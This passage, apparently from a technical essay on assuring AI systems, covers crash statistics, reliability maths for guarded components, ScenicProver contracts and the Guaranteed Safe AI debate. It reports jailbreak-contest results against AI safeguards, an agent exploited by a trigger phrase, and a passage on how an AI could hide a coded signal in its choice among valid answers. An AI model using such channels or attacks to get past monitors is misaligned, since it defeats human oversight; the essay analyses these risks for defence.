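The comparison has limits that more miles would not remove. The human drivers include people who were drunk or distracted, and the cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, so a missing report could leave a serious crash uncounted. These limits affect what the result covers, but their effect would have to be very large to cancel a twentyfold difference.

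Deaths are much harder to assess. Even if none of the 271.3 million miles had involved a fatal crash, the 3/n bound would be about 11 deaths per billion miles, close to the American average for human drivers. The same miles can therefore provide strong evidence about serious injuries but almost none about whether the fleet kills fewer people. To demonstrate a tenfold improvement, the fleet would need about 11 times as many miles, all without a death, and its software would change while it drove them.

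Before releasing a new version, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument supported by test results and other evidence. It uses these crash statistics only afterwards, to check that process.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Attackers search for messages that will make an agent fail, whereas road users don't usually search for situations that will make a car crash. Suppose a refund agent approves any request containing a certain odd phrase, which appears in one ordinary message in ten million. A million random test messages will probably all pass. The engineer can then correctly conclude that the agent fails on fewer than three ordinary messages in a million, but an attacker who finds the phrase will succeed every time.

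In the formula for the probability of failure on demand, the attacker replaces O(x), the frequency of each ordinary input, with a choice of inputs that make the agent fail. The same agent's failure rate then rises from one in ten million to 100 per cent.

Testing with real attackers is more informative, though it doesn't give a stable rate either. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models to try to break their safeguards, and 2.8 per cent of the messages succeeded. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3 to 11.4 per cent. About a quarter of the people (1,179) succeeded at least once, with an average of 133 successes each. They may have been more skilled or more persistent than the rest, but either way the 2.8 per cent describes this group of attackers, and a more skilled group could do much better against the same models.

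In an earlier contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded, a similar overall rate of 3.4 per cent (Gray Swan, 2025). The news site The Decoder reported that every system broke at least some of its own rules. The small drop in the success rate between the two contests is not good evidence that models became safer, because the models and the attackers were different.

Even at 0.3 per cent, the best rate in the 2026 contest, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

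## How guarantees of parts combine into a guarantee of the whole

Tests alone can't show that a learned component almost never fails, so engineers add other components, such as a guard, and then have to work out how reliable the combination is. Multiplying the failure rates, the obvious method, gives a far too optimistic answer for most pairs of components.

### Two components that fail on the same cases

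Suppose a car has two obstacle detectors, each of which misses one obstacle in 1,000. The car is in danger only if both miss the same obstacle. If the detectors failed independently, this would happen with one obstacle in a million.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of obstacles appear in fog, and that each detector misses a tenth of those and no others. Each detector still misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall. But even if the two fail independently within the fog, the share of all obstacles that both miss is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million found by multiplying the overall rates.

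In general, let θ_A and θ_B be the chances that components A and B fail on a particular case. These vary from case to case, and their averages are the overall failure rates p_A and p_B. If the two fail independently on any given case, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In the fog example it is 0.000099, which accounts for 99 per cent of the joint failures.

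*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes experiments in which developers wrote several versions of a program independently. The versions did not fail independently, because some inputs were harder to handle correctly than others. A second version can still make a system much more reliable, but engineers rarely know the covariance between the versions' failures, so they can't say how much it will help a particular system.

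The problem is worse if both components are copies of one AI model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another and a fixed program scored both. When the two agents used the same Mistral model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks on which either failed. Each agent failed on about 39 per cent of tasks, so both failed on about 37 per cent. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on only 15 per cent.

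Giving the second agent a different model reduced this overlap significantly, so sharing a model was part of the cause. When the models differed, whether they came from different companies made no significant difference. Some of the overlap may also come from hard tasks, or from errors that the first agent passed to the second.

### A component that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby found that engineers can multiply probabilities if one component is simple enough. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station's main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was that the system fail on at most one demand in 1,000. A second, hard-wired system was much simpler and might have had no design faults. Either system could shut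 down the reactor.

For a component like the second one, engineers can estimate its *probability of imperfection*, the chance that it contains at least one fault that could cause a critical failure. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and let p_B now be the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both components fail, so

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B.$$

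The inequality holds because a perfect B never fails. Multiplying the probabilities is valid because, once both are known, A's failure on a particular demand doesn't change the probability that B contains a fault. Fog may make two detectors more likely to fail at the same moment, but it can't introduce a fault into B's design. The bound allows for these simultaneous failures because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A fails.

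If both figures are one in 1,000, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. By the 3/n bound, engineers could support A's figure with 3,000 tests without a failure, whereas supporting the one-in-a-million figure by testing the whole system would take three million. The argument does not depend on how A works, so A can be a neural network that gives random answers.

The one-in-a-million figure is an average over two possibilities. With probability 0.999, B is perfect and the system never fails. With probability 0.001, B has a fault, and in the worst case the system fails about 1,000 times in a million demands.

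A component can meet its specification and still be imperfect in this sense. If a double refund counts as a critical failure, the refund guard that checks only the order price is imperfect, even if its proof is sound. The probability of imperfection must therefore include the chance of a wrong specification as well as of errors in the proof or the proof software.

We can picture the probability of imperfection as the share of programs that contain a critical fault, among a large number that similar teams have written for the same purpose and checked in the same way. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from one in 100 to one in 10,000 credible for a simple component with a machine-checked proof. They admit that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities, so these values are expert judgements, unlike A's failure rate, which engineers can measure.

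### When an attacker controls the first component

A's failure rate is an average over ordinary demands. If an attacker can make A fail at will, p_A becomes 1 and the bound becomes

$$1 \times p_B = p_B.$$

In the example, the bound rises from one in a million to one in 1,000. Engineers can lower it only by becoming more confident in the guard. Making a language model harder to fool doesn't lower the bound as long as some attacker can still fool the model.

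If the probability that a guard is imperfect is one in 1,000, an attacker's chance of ever getting past it is at most 0.1 per cent, even after a million attempts, because a perfect guard stops every attempt. By contrast, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get past a model that gives in to one attack in 1,000.

For this to hold, the guard must work perfectly on every input an attacker could send, including inputs no ordinary customer would send. The attacker must also be unable to switch the guard off or tamper with it.

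### Needless interventions

A guard can also fail by intervening when nothing is wrong. No other component has to fail for this to happen, so A's reliability gives no protection. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the two kinds of failure separately. For a system in which a guard monitors a main controller, they bound the expected cost per hour by

$$c_1\,(M_1 + F_A\,P_{B1}) + c_2\,(M_2 + F_{B2}\,P_{B2}).$$

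The first bracket is the rate of dangerous failures that the guard misses, each causing a loss of c₁. F_A is the controller's failure rate, and P_B1 is the probability that the guard has a fault that makes it miss danger. The second bracket is the rate of needless interventions, each causing a loss of c₂. P_B2 is the probability that the guard has a fault that causes needless interventions, and F_B2 is how often such a fault causes them. M₁ and M₂ cover failures in parts that the guard and the controller share, such as sensors.

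Suppose a learned controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and each failure costs £10 million. Without a guard, the expected cost is £1,000 an hour. A guard with a one in 1,000 chance of missing each failure reduces this to £1 an hour.

Now suppose there is a one in 100 chance that the guard has a fault that stops the vehicle needlessly every ten hours. If each stop costs £500, needless stops add 50 pence an hour. If a sudden stop on a motorway costs £50,000 on average, they add £50 an hour. The guard is still well worth having, but its needless stops now account for nearly all of the remaining cost.

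In 1997 a monitor made an emergency worse on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft stalled and actually rolled that fast, the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as designed, so a proof that its code matched the design would not have helped.

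Avoiding false alarms can also be dangerous. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

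According to Littlewood and Rushby, aircraft guidelines already allowed a system at level A, the most critical, to combine a level C main component with a level A monitor. The draft aviation standard for machine learning only goes up to level C. If regulators applied the same rule to learned components, a neural network could be the main component of a level A system as long as its monitor met level A.

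### When the estimates are uncertain

The theorem assumes that engineers know p_A and p_B. In practice they have to estimate both, and the same doubt can affect both estimates. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the developers misunderstood the requirements. Both probabilities are 19 in 10,000 if they did and one in 10,000 if they didn't. Each probability then averages one in 1,000, but their product averages 1.8 in a million, not the one in a million that multiplying the averages gives.

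Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault that defeats both components at once, such as a misunderstood requirement:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + p_A \times p_B.$$

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, which was also the recommended limit for claims about common faults in British nuclear systems. With one in 1,000 for A and one in 100 for B, the total is about two in 100,000. If engineers improved both components to one in 10,000, the product of A and B would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. Past a certain point, further work on either component barely lowers the total unless the engineers also reduce their doubts about what the two have in common.

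Another method, which Littlewood developed with Andrey Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that A's failure rate is below one in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000. The doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to 15 per cent, so the assessor can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure rate is below one in 100 million, even if the two estimates could be wrong for the same reason.

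Doubt about the claims made for each component can affect the combined failure rate more than the claimed rates do. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) consider an assessor who is 95 per cent confident that component A fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and 95 per cent confident that component B fails on at most one in 100. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one in ten million, with 90 per cent confidence. But the assessor has made no claim about the remaining cases, and in the worst of them both components always fail, so the average failure rate could be as high as one in 20.

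The assessor can lower this average by ruling out extreme cases, though someone has to justify ruling them out with certainty. If A's failure rate is certainly no worse than one in 1,000 and B's figure is certainly no worse than one in ten, the average is at most about five in a million.

### A nearly perfect guard

Testing is a poor way to establish that a component is perfect, because a component that fails on one demand in a billion will pass the same tests. Under the most pessimistic assumptions that Zhao and colleagues studied, even an infinite number of clean tests would not raise confidence in perfection. They therefore call B "quasi-perfect" if its failure rate is at most some very small number ε. If p_B now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

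$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon\,(1 - p_B) + p_A\,p_B.$$

The added term, ε, covers a quasi-perfect B that fails occasionally. If p_A and p_B are both one in 1,000 and ε is one in ten million, the bound is 1.1 in a million.

How small ε must be depends on how the system is used. A reactor's protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. If ε is one in 10,000, a quasi-perfect system has a 99 per cent chance of handling all 100 demands. But that ε is 100 times the product of one in a million, so claiming one in a million for the whole system requires a much smaller ε.

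Clean tests raise confidence in quasi-perfection, but slowly. In one illustration, the assessor starts out at least 90 per cent confident that B is perfect, and ε is one in a million. The bound on p_B is then about 10 per cent after one clean test, 2.5 per cent after 100,000, and about one in a million after ten million.

This refinement is little use against attackers, because ε describes random demands. To protect against attackers, the guard has to be perfect.

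### Contracts

Many systems have more than two components, and the components usually depend on one another instead of acting as backups. A car's braking software, for example, works only if the sensors give it an accurate distance. Engineers can state such dependencies in *contracts*, which specify what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Let 𝒜 be the set of behaviours that satisfy the assumption and 𝒢 the set that satisfy the guarantee. A component meets its contract if each of its behaviours in 𝒜 is also in 𝒢. A laser sensor's contract might be "if there is no rain or snow, the measured distance is within 0.1 metres of the true distance". In heavy snow, the sensor can report any distance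 without breaking this contract.

One contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A laser that also works in rain and is accurate to 0.05 metres has such a contract, so engineers can install it without rechecking the rest of the car.

The combined contract guarantees everything that the components' separate contracts guarantee. It assumes only that every component's assumption holds whenever every component keeps its guarantee. For example, if the braking software assumes an accurate distance and the laser provides one in clear weather, the pair needs to assume only clear weather.

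A learned component may not satisfy the contract written for it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes such contracts as recording what engineers expect and says evidence is still needed that the component meets them. The paper lists combining different kinds of evidence as an open problem.

### Adding up the chances of failure

For a learned component, the evidence usually shows only that the contract holds with some probability. Suppose one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂. The first fails with probability at most 1 − p₁ and the second with probability at most 1 − p₂. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of these, so

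$$P(\text{both hold}) \ge 1 - (1 - p_1) - (1 - p_2) = p_1 + p_2 - 1.$$

If each of two contracts holds with probability 99 per cent, both hold with probability at least 98 per cent, because the chance that either fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. This bound is valid however the failures are related. Multiplying the two probabilities would give 98.01 per cent, which is barely higher and assumes the failures are independent.

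Multiplying probabilities is also less dangerous here than it was for the two obstacle detectors. If all the components have to work, the system fails less often when their failures coincide than when they happen at different times. With two components whose failures tend to occur together, multiplying therefore underestimates the system's reliability, which is a cautious error. As Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, the same tendency makes multiplying unsafe for backups, where the system fails only if all of them do.

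The sum becomes less useful as the number of components grows. If a hundred contracts each hold with probability 99.9 per cent, they all hold with probability at least 90 per cent. If each holds with probability 99 per cent, the lower bound falls to zero, although all hundred would hold with probability 37 per cent if they were independent.

### A braking system in ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents a tool that combines contracts in this way. The tool accepts a proof in Lean, a set of simulated tests, or an assumption with a stated probability and confidence. It then calculates a guarantee for the whole system and lists the evidence behind it.

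The first example is an emergency braking system that has to keep a car more than 5 metres behind the car in front. The car measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. If the true distance is 20 metres and the readings are 19.95, 20.08 and 35, the car uses 20.08. The middle reading is always accurate to within 0.1 metres if at least two of the sensors are.

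The analysis draws on several kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The radar is accurate if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide | Assumed | 100% |
| The laser is accurate without rain or snow | Assumed | 100% |
| The speedometer is accurate | Assumed | 100% |
| Full braking slows the car as expected | Assumed | At least 99%, with 99.9% confidence |
| The filter picks the middle reading | Lean proof | 100% |
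| The car brakes fully if the measured distance is too short | Lean proof | 100% |
| The distance is accurate in all other conditions | 8 hours of simulation | At least 93.34%, with 99.9% confidence |

In about 35 per cent of the simulated situations, the car in front is wide enough for the radar and the weather is clear enough for the laser. The assumptions and proofs together guarantee an accurate distance in these situations, so the tool counts them as passes and spends all its simulation time on the other 65 per cent. In general, if a proof covers a share w of the situations and tests show that the contract holds with probability at least p in the rest, it holds overall with probability at least

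$$w + (1 - w)\,p.$$

ScenicProver counts passes and failures across all the situations it samples, so it doesn't need the exact value of w. It counted 5,322 passes and 197 failures, which shows that the distance is accurate with probability at least 95.59 per cent. Adding the 99 per cent for the brakes and subtracting 100 gives 94.59 per cent for the whole system.

The tool multiplies confidences, so two results with 99.9 per cent confidence each give 99.8 per cent together. This assumes that the evidence is independent, meaning that a misleading result from one set of tests doesn't make a misleading result from another more likely. Vin and colleagues could avoid this assumption by adding the doubts instead, as Littlewood and Povyakalo do, and would still get 99.8 per cent here. But if two results rely on the same wrong assumption, their stated confidences are wrong, and neither method corrects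 them.

Vin and colleagues also ran a baseline analysis for the same eight hours without the sensor guarantees, which gave only 91.55 per cent. They describe it as testing the whole system, but the detailed output shows that it tested only the distance measurement and relied on the same assumptions and proofs for the rest of the car.

The baseline recorded 220 failures in 3,594 completed tests, or 6.1 per cent. The other analysis, which counted the proved situations as passes, found failures in 3.6 per cent of situations. The two rates should be about the same if the proved situations never fail, but they differ by more than chance would explain. Either the two sets of simulations differed in some other way, or the simulated sensors sometimes broke the guarantees that the analysis assumed.

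If the baseline had also found failures in 3.6 per cent of its tests, it would have reached about 94.4 per cent. Most of the three-point improvement therefore comes from the unexplained difference in failure rates, and only about 0.2 points from the time the proofs saved.

### A drone in ScenicProver

The second example gives a cleaner comparison. A drone has to fly along a wall in wind, staying more than a metre from both the wall and the ground. It also has to move closer whenever it is far enough away, so a drone that only kept its distance would not meet the specification. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors.

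Vin and colleagues assume that the satellite readings are accurate when reception is good, that the camera system is accurate in light wind, and that the drone follows its commands closely enough if the wind isn't too strong. They prove in Lean that the controllers and the filter for the readings work. Together, the assumptions and proofs cover 53 per cent of the simulated situations.

In eight hours, the tool simulated 1,738 flights in the remaining 47 per cent and found no failures. It also counted 1,980 situations covered by the proofs as passes, for a total of 3,718. The baseline, which tested the whole drone, ran 1,752 flights, also without failure.

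By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, the highest failure rate consistent with n clean tests at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 6.9/n. This gives 0.19 per cent for the combined analysis and 0.39 per cent for the baseline, so the guarantees are 99.81 and 99.61 per cent. The proofs roughly halved the upper bound on the failure rate that eight hours of testing could establish.

Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand, but Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Nobody has to trust Claude Code to accept these proofs, because ScenicProver writes the theorem statements itself and Lean checks the proofs.

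Both guarantees apply only to the simulated car and drone, and both depend on specifications for imaginary sensors, which Vin and colleagues use in place of guarantees a manufacturer might give. Even a guarantee of 99.81 per cent allows almost two failures in 1,000 flights. The examples therefore show how to get more from a fixed amount of testing, but not how to reach the reliability that aviation requires.

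### Contracts for language-model agents

ScenicProver needs only a separate probability for each contract. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for AI agents that also uses information about how the parts behave together. In its example, a care-home robot plans its rounds with a language model. One layer checks the plan against the user's request and the rules, another checks that the surroundings are suitable, and the last prevents collisions during movement. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption.

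The sum from the previous examples extends to three layers as p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. Bensalem and colleagues prefer to multiply conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{safe}) = P(1)\,P(2 \mid 1)\,P(3 \mid 1, 2).$$

Here P(2 | 1) is the probability that layer 2 works when layer 1 has worked. If layer 1 works 95 per cent of the time, layer 2 works in 98 per cent of those cases, and layer 3 works in 99 per cent of the cases where both have worked, the robot is safe about 92.2 per cent of the time. The calculation is exact and does not assume that the layers are independent, but it requires data on how each layer performs when the earlier ones have worked.

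Another of their formulas, presented as a lower bound on safety, is wrong. It adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together to p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. Suppose one language model runs all three layers, and they fail together 10 per cent of the time and never separately. The formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, or 100 per cent, but the robot is safe only 90 per cent of the time. The correct formula also subtracts the probability that all three layers fail together. Engineers who used the published version could overstate safety when a shared model causes the failures.

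Bensalem and colleagues have not tested the design on a real agent. They acknowledge that each step of an agent's work depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical methods, which assume independent observations, don't directly apply. Engineers would have to remeasure the probabilities whenever the language model changed. Bensalem and colleagues regard ScenicProver as the closest existing model for estimating these probabilities.

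Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a more practical way to use data on parts that fail together. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60 per cent of tasks, and all three have to succeed. From these rates alone, the guaranteed success rate is zero, because 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 is negative. Now suppose tests show that each pair succeeds together on 46.5 per cent of tasks. Agent 2 then succeeds together with agent 1 on 46.5 per cent of tasks and together with agent 3 on 46.5 per cent. Both groups of tasks lie within the 60 per cent on which agent 2 succeeds, so they must overlap on at least

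$$0.465 + 0.465 - 0.6 = 0.33$$

of all tasks. The three agents therefore all succeed at least 33 per cent of the time.

For longer chains, a computer searches every pattern of joint success and failure that fits the measurements and reports the lowest success rate for the whole chain, allowing for sampling error. On data from a four-stage system, the guaranteed rate was 24.6 per cent using the success rates of single stages and pairs, and 41.2 per cent when the success rates of each group of three were added.

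If engineers can run the whole chain on the same tasks, they can count how often it succeeds. The search is useful when they have data on some stages together but not on the complete system. In both cases, the tasks in the test must be independent, and the result applies only to the same mix of tasks, the same model versions and the same arrangement of agents.

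## What every guarantee assumes about the world

All these calculations start from premises about the world. The braking proof assumes that the lorry is where the sensor puts it and that the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s². If either premise is false, the car can crash even if the mathematics is correct. Sceptics argue that for many uses of AI, especially the dangerous ones, nobody can establish the premises well enough for a guarantee to mean much.

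### Guards that depend on learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby split a world model into two parts. The *local model* records what is currently around the system, such as the road layout and the positions of other cars. The *domain model* describes how those things behave, such as how quickly a car can stop. A guard starts from the local model and uses the domain model to predict the result of a proposed action.

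Engineers can often write a guard's domain model by hand and verify the software that uses it, but the local model is harder. The guard that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside its airspace needs only conventional navigation. A guard on a self-driving car needs the positions of pedestrians, which it usually gets from neural networks that process camera images and laser scans. Engineers may be able to verify this guard's rules, but they can't guarantee that the guard as a whole will work correctly, because it may apply those rules to an inaccurate local model.

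On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Bloomfield and Rushby list how the software classified her from then on:

| Time before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
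| 5.6 seconds | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 seconds | Other | Laser |
| 4.2 seconds | Vehicle | Laser |
| 3.8 to 2.7 seconds | Alternating between vehicle and other | Laser |
| 2.6 seconds | Bicycle | Laser |
| 1.5 seconds | Unknown | Laser |
| 1.2 seconds | Bicycle | Laser |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels about 98 metres in 5.6 seconds and needs only 19 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². But because the classification kept changing, the software never determined where she was going. Its developers also hadn't programmed it to react to jaywalkers, as Smart Cities Dive reported, so the domain model was wrong as well as the local model.

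An engineer could have proved that the car would brake whenever an object's predicted path crossed the car's. Even with a correct proof, the car would still have hit her, because the software never predicted her path correctly.

Other safeguards failed too. The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only lessen the severity of a crash. It relied on the human operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision-avoidance system, which might have served as a backup, switched off automatically during Uber's tests. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, but this is Uber's own claim about a single case it already knew about.

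One remedy is a simple guard that brakes for any obstacle ahead without trying to identify it, but this covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against cars crossing at junctions.

Another is a second perception system that draws a cautious box around every object without classifying it. Such a system would not have had to decide whether Herzberg was a vehicle or a bicycle. But a car that treats every object as a serious obstacle may brake hard for an empty cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby think a simpler local model might be more trustworthy, though they admit this is hard to show.

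### Proofs about a model of the world

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI have concentrated on difficulties with the domain model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

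Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect someone, researchers would have to simulate the virus and the person's whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. They would also need to know the body's initial state. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

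Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal who later became director of ARIA's programme, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be accurate without being exact. It might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. What the proof needs is a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows everything the real system could do and possibly more. If B_real is the set of real behaviours, B_model the set that the model allows and S the set of safe behaviours, then

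$$B_{\text{real}} \subseteq B_{\text{model}} \;\text{ and }\; B_{\text{model}} \subseteq S \quad \text{together imply} \quad B_{\text{real}} \subseteq S.$$

The cautious engineer who assumed braking at 5 m/s² was overapproximating. The proof holds as long as the car brakes at least that hard. On an icy road, the car might manage only 3 m/s². If it started braking about 40 metres from the lorry, as the guard requires, it would hit the lorry at more than 12 metres per second. Overapproximation removes the need for precise data, but somebody still has to justify the assumption that real conditions will never go beyond the chosen limit.

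For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. This requires modelling pairs of proteins on a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. It would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. The proof would also cover only one kind of harm, and Dickson points out that someone could use gene editing to insert dangerous DNA directly into human cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proofs about biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

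Some of Dickson's criticism does not apply to Guaranteed Safe AI. Dickson says that its advocates mostly hope to prove failure rates of zero, but Martinez Suñe replied under the essay that a specification can include a probability of harm, as the corridor robot's does. Dickson also says that guarantees may hold only for short periods. Ammann answers with a version of the Simplex architecture, whose short checks together give a lasting guarantee as long as the model stays accurate.

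The disagreement about people is harder to resolve. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The post offers no method. Ammann thinks Guaranteed Safe AI suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Dickson believes all the most serious threats from AI eventually involve people. Ammann replies that proofs about software and infrastructure would still make it much harder for criminals or rogue AI systems to cause large-scale damage.

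Progress since 2024 has not settled this. Dickson already expected AI to help with proofs, and Anthropic's work on open-source libraries shows that it has. Dickson doubted that AI would help as much with building models and writing specifications. Ammann wants AI to assist human experts with both, not replace them, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could otherwise introduce errors that nobody would notice.

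Even a correct proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a DNA synthesiser contains no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, supported by special hardware, to tie a proof to a particular system. Such authentication can show that nobody has swapped the software, but a buyer would still have to trust whoever made and inspected the hardware.

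### What the specification leaves out

Bloomfield and Rushby call Guaranteed Safe AI speculative while explaining why they doubt that anyone can understand a learned system well enough to show it is free of faults. This doubt has limited force against the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, because their verifier can treat the AI as a black box.

Bloomfield and Rushby make a more damaging criticism in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They welcome Guaranteed Safe AI as an exception to the weak methods in most AI safety frameworks, but find that it covers only three of the eight steps in developing a critical system: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying that the system meets them. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis (working out what could go wrong) or a check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. It also lacks an overall assurance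 case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these steps may be implicit, but consider them the most difficult and the most likely to fail.

Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. Boeing had not dealt adequately with the danger of a fault in a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A proof that MCAS met its specification would not have revealed this.

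Ammann replies that engineers can list the states a particular system must avoid in a particular setting without defining safety in general. They can then use AI to search for surprising behaviour that the list permits. Other people can also read and criticise an explicit specification. These measures should expose some missing hazards, but they can't show that none remain.

A capable AI might also hide something harmful in an answer that meets the specification. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. If the task is to list the prime factors of 8,051 in ascending order, the AI can either answer "83, 97" or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information. But if 1,024 delivery schedules are equally good, the AI can convey ten bits by choosing among them, enough for a short coded signal. For such tasks, Ammann would limit how much information the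 choice can carry.

### From the simulator to the real world

Many guarantees rely on a simulator, which is also a world model. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. Ammann cites this as evidence that a model can leave out much of the physical detail and still be good enough, in this case to beat most people. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the error this approximation introduces. The stakes are also low, since a robot that misjudges a ball only loses a point.

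A simple calculation shows how much the gap between simulation and reality can matter. Suppose a simulator represents real flights correctly except for a share d of them, such as flights in a kind of gust it never produces. If the failure rate in simulation is at most p_sim, the real rate satisfies

$$p_{\text{real}} \le (1-d)\,p_{\text{sim}} + d.$$

The ScenicProver drone had a failure rate of at most 0.19 per cent in simulation. If d, the allowance for differences between simulation and reality, is 1 per cent, the guarantee for real flights is a failure rate of at most about 1.19 per cent. More simulation can reduce the 0.19, but the total will never fall below 1 per cent. To support aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to show that conditions missing from the simulator are about that rare, or that the system is safe in them.

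Engineers can sometimes change the world to fit the model instead, for example by giving a shuttle bus its own track. Limiting a self-driving car to motorways also reduces surprises, though the car must then detect when it has left the conditions its guarantee covers.

### Monitoring the premises

Engineers can check some premises while the system runs. Suppose the safety argument for a self-driving car includes the claim that it stays at least a metre from pedestrians. The car can record every time it comes closer, even if nobody gets hurt. If one car comes too close unusually often, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the software or the safety argument is probably wrong. Engineers call such measurements *safety performance indicators*, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for them.

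A car can also compare its sensor readings with its local model's predictions. Suppose it has been following a vehicle that suddenly disappears from view. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a slower, more deliberate part of the software should look for an explanation, such as a white lorry that is blocking the view but went undetected against pale clouds. The software can add the possible lorry to the local model, and the car can change lanes as a precaution.

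In the Uber crash, the unstable classification was itself a warning. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the software had reclassified Herzberg twice in 1.4 seconds, and the car was still more than 70 metres away. A monitor that slowed the car whenever a nearby object's classification kept changing might have saved her, though it would also sometimes slow the car needlessly.

Ammann proposes a similar monitor for Guaranteed Safe AI, which would switch to a more cautious controller when observations don't match the world model. A commenter on Ammann's post called runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This objection overlooks that the system is guaranteed to be safe only if the model is accurate. A monitor provides evidence about whether it still is.

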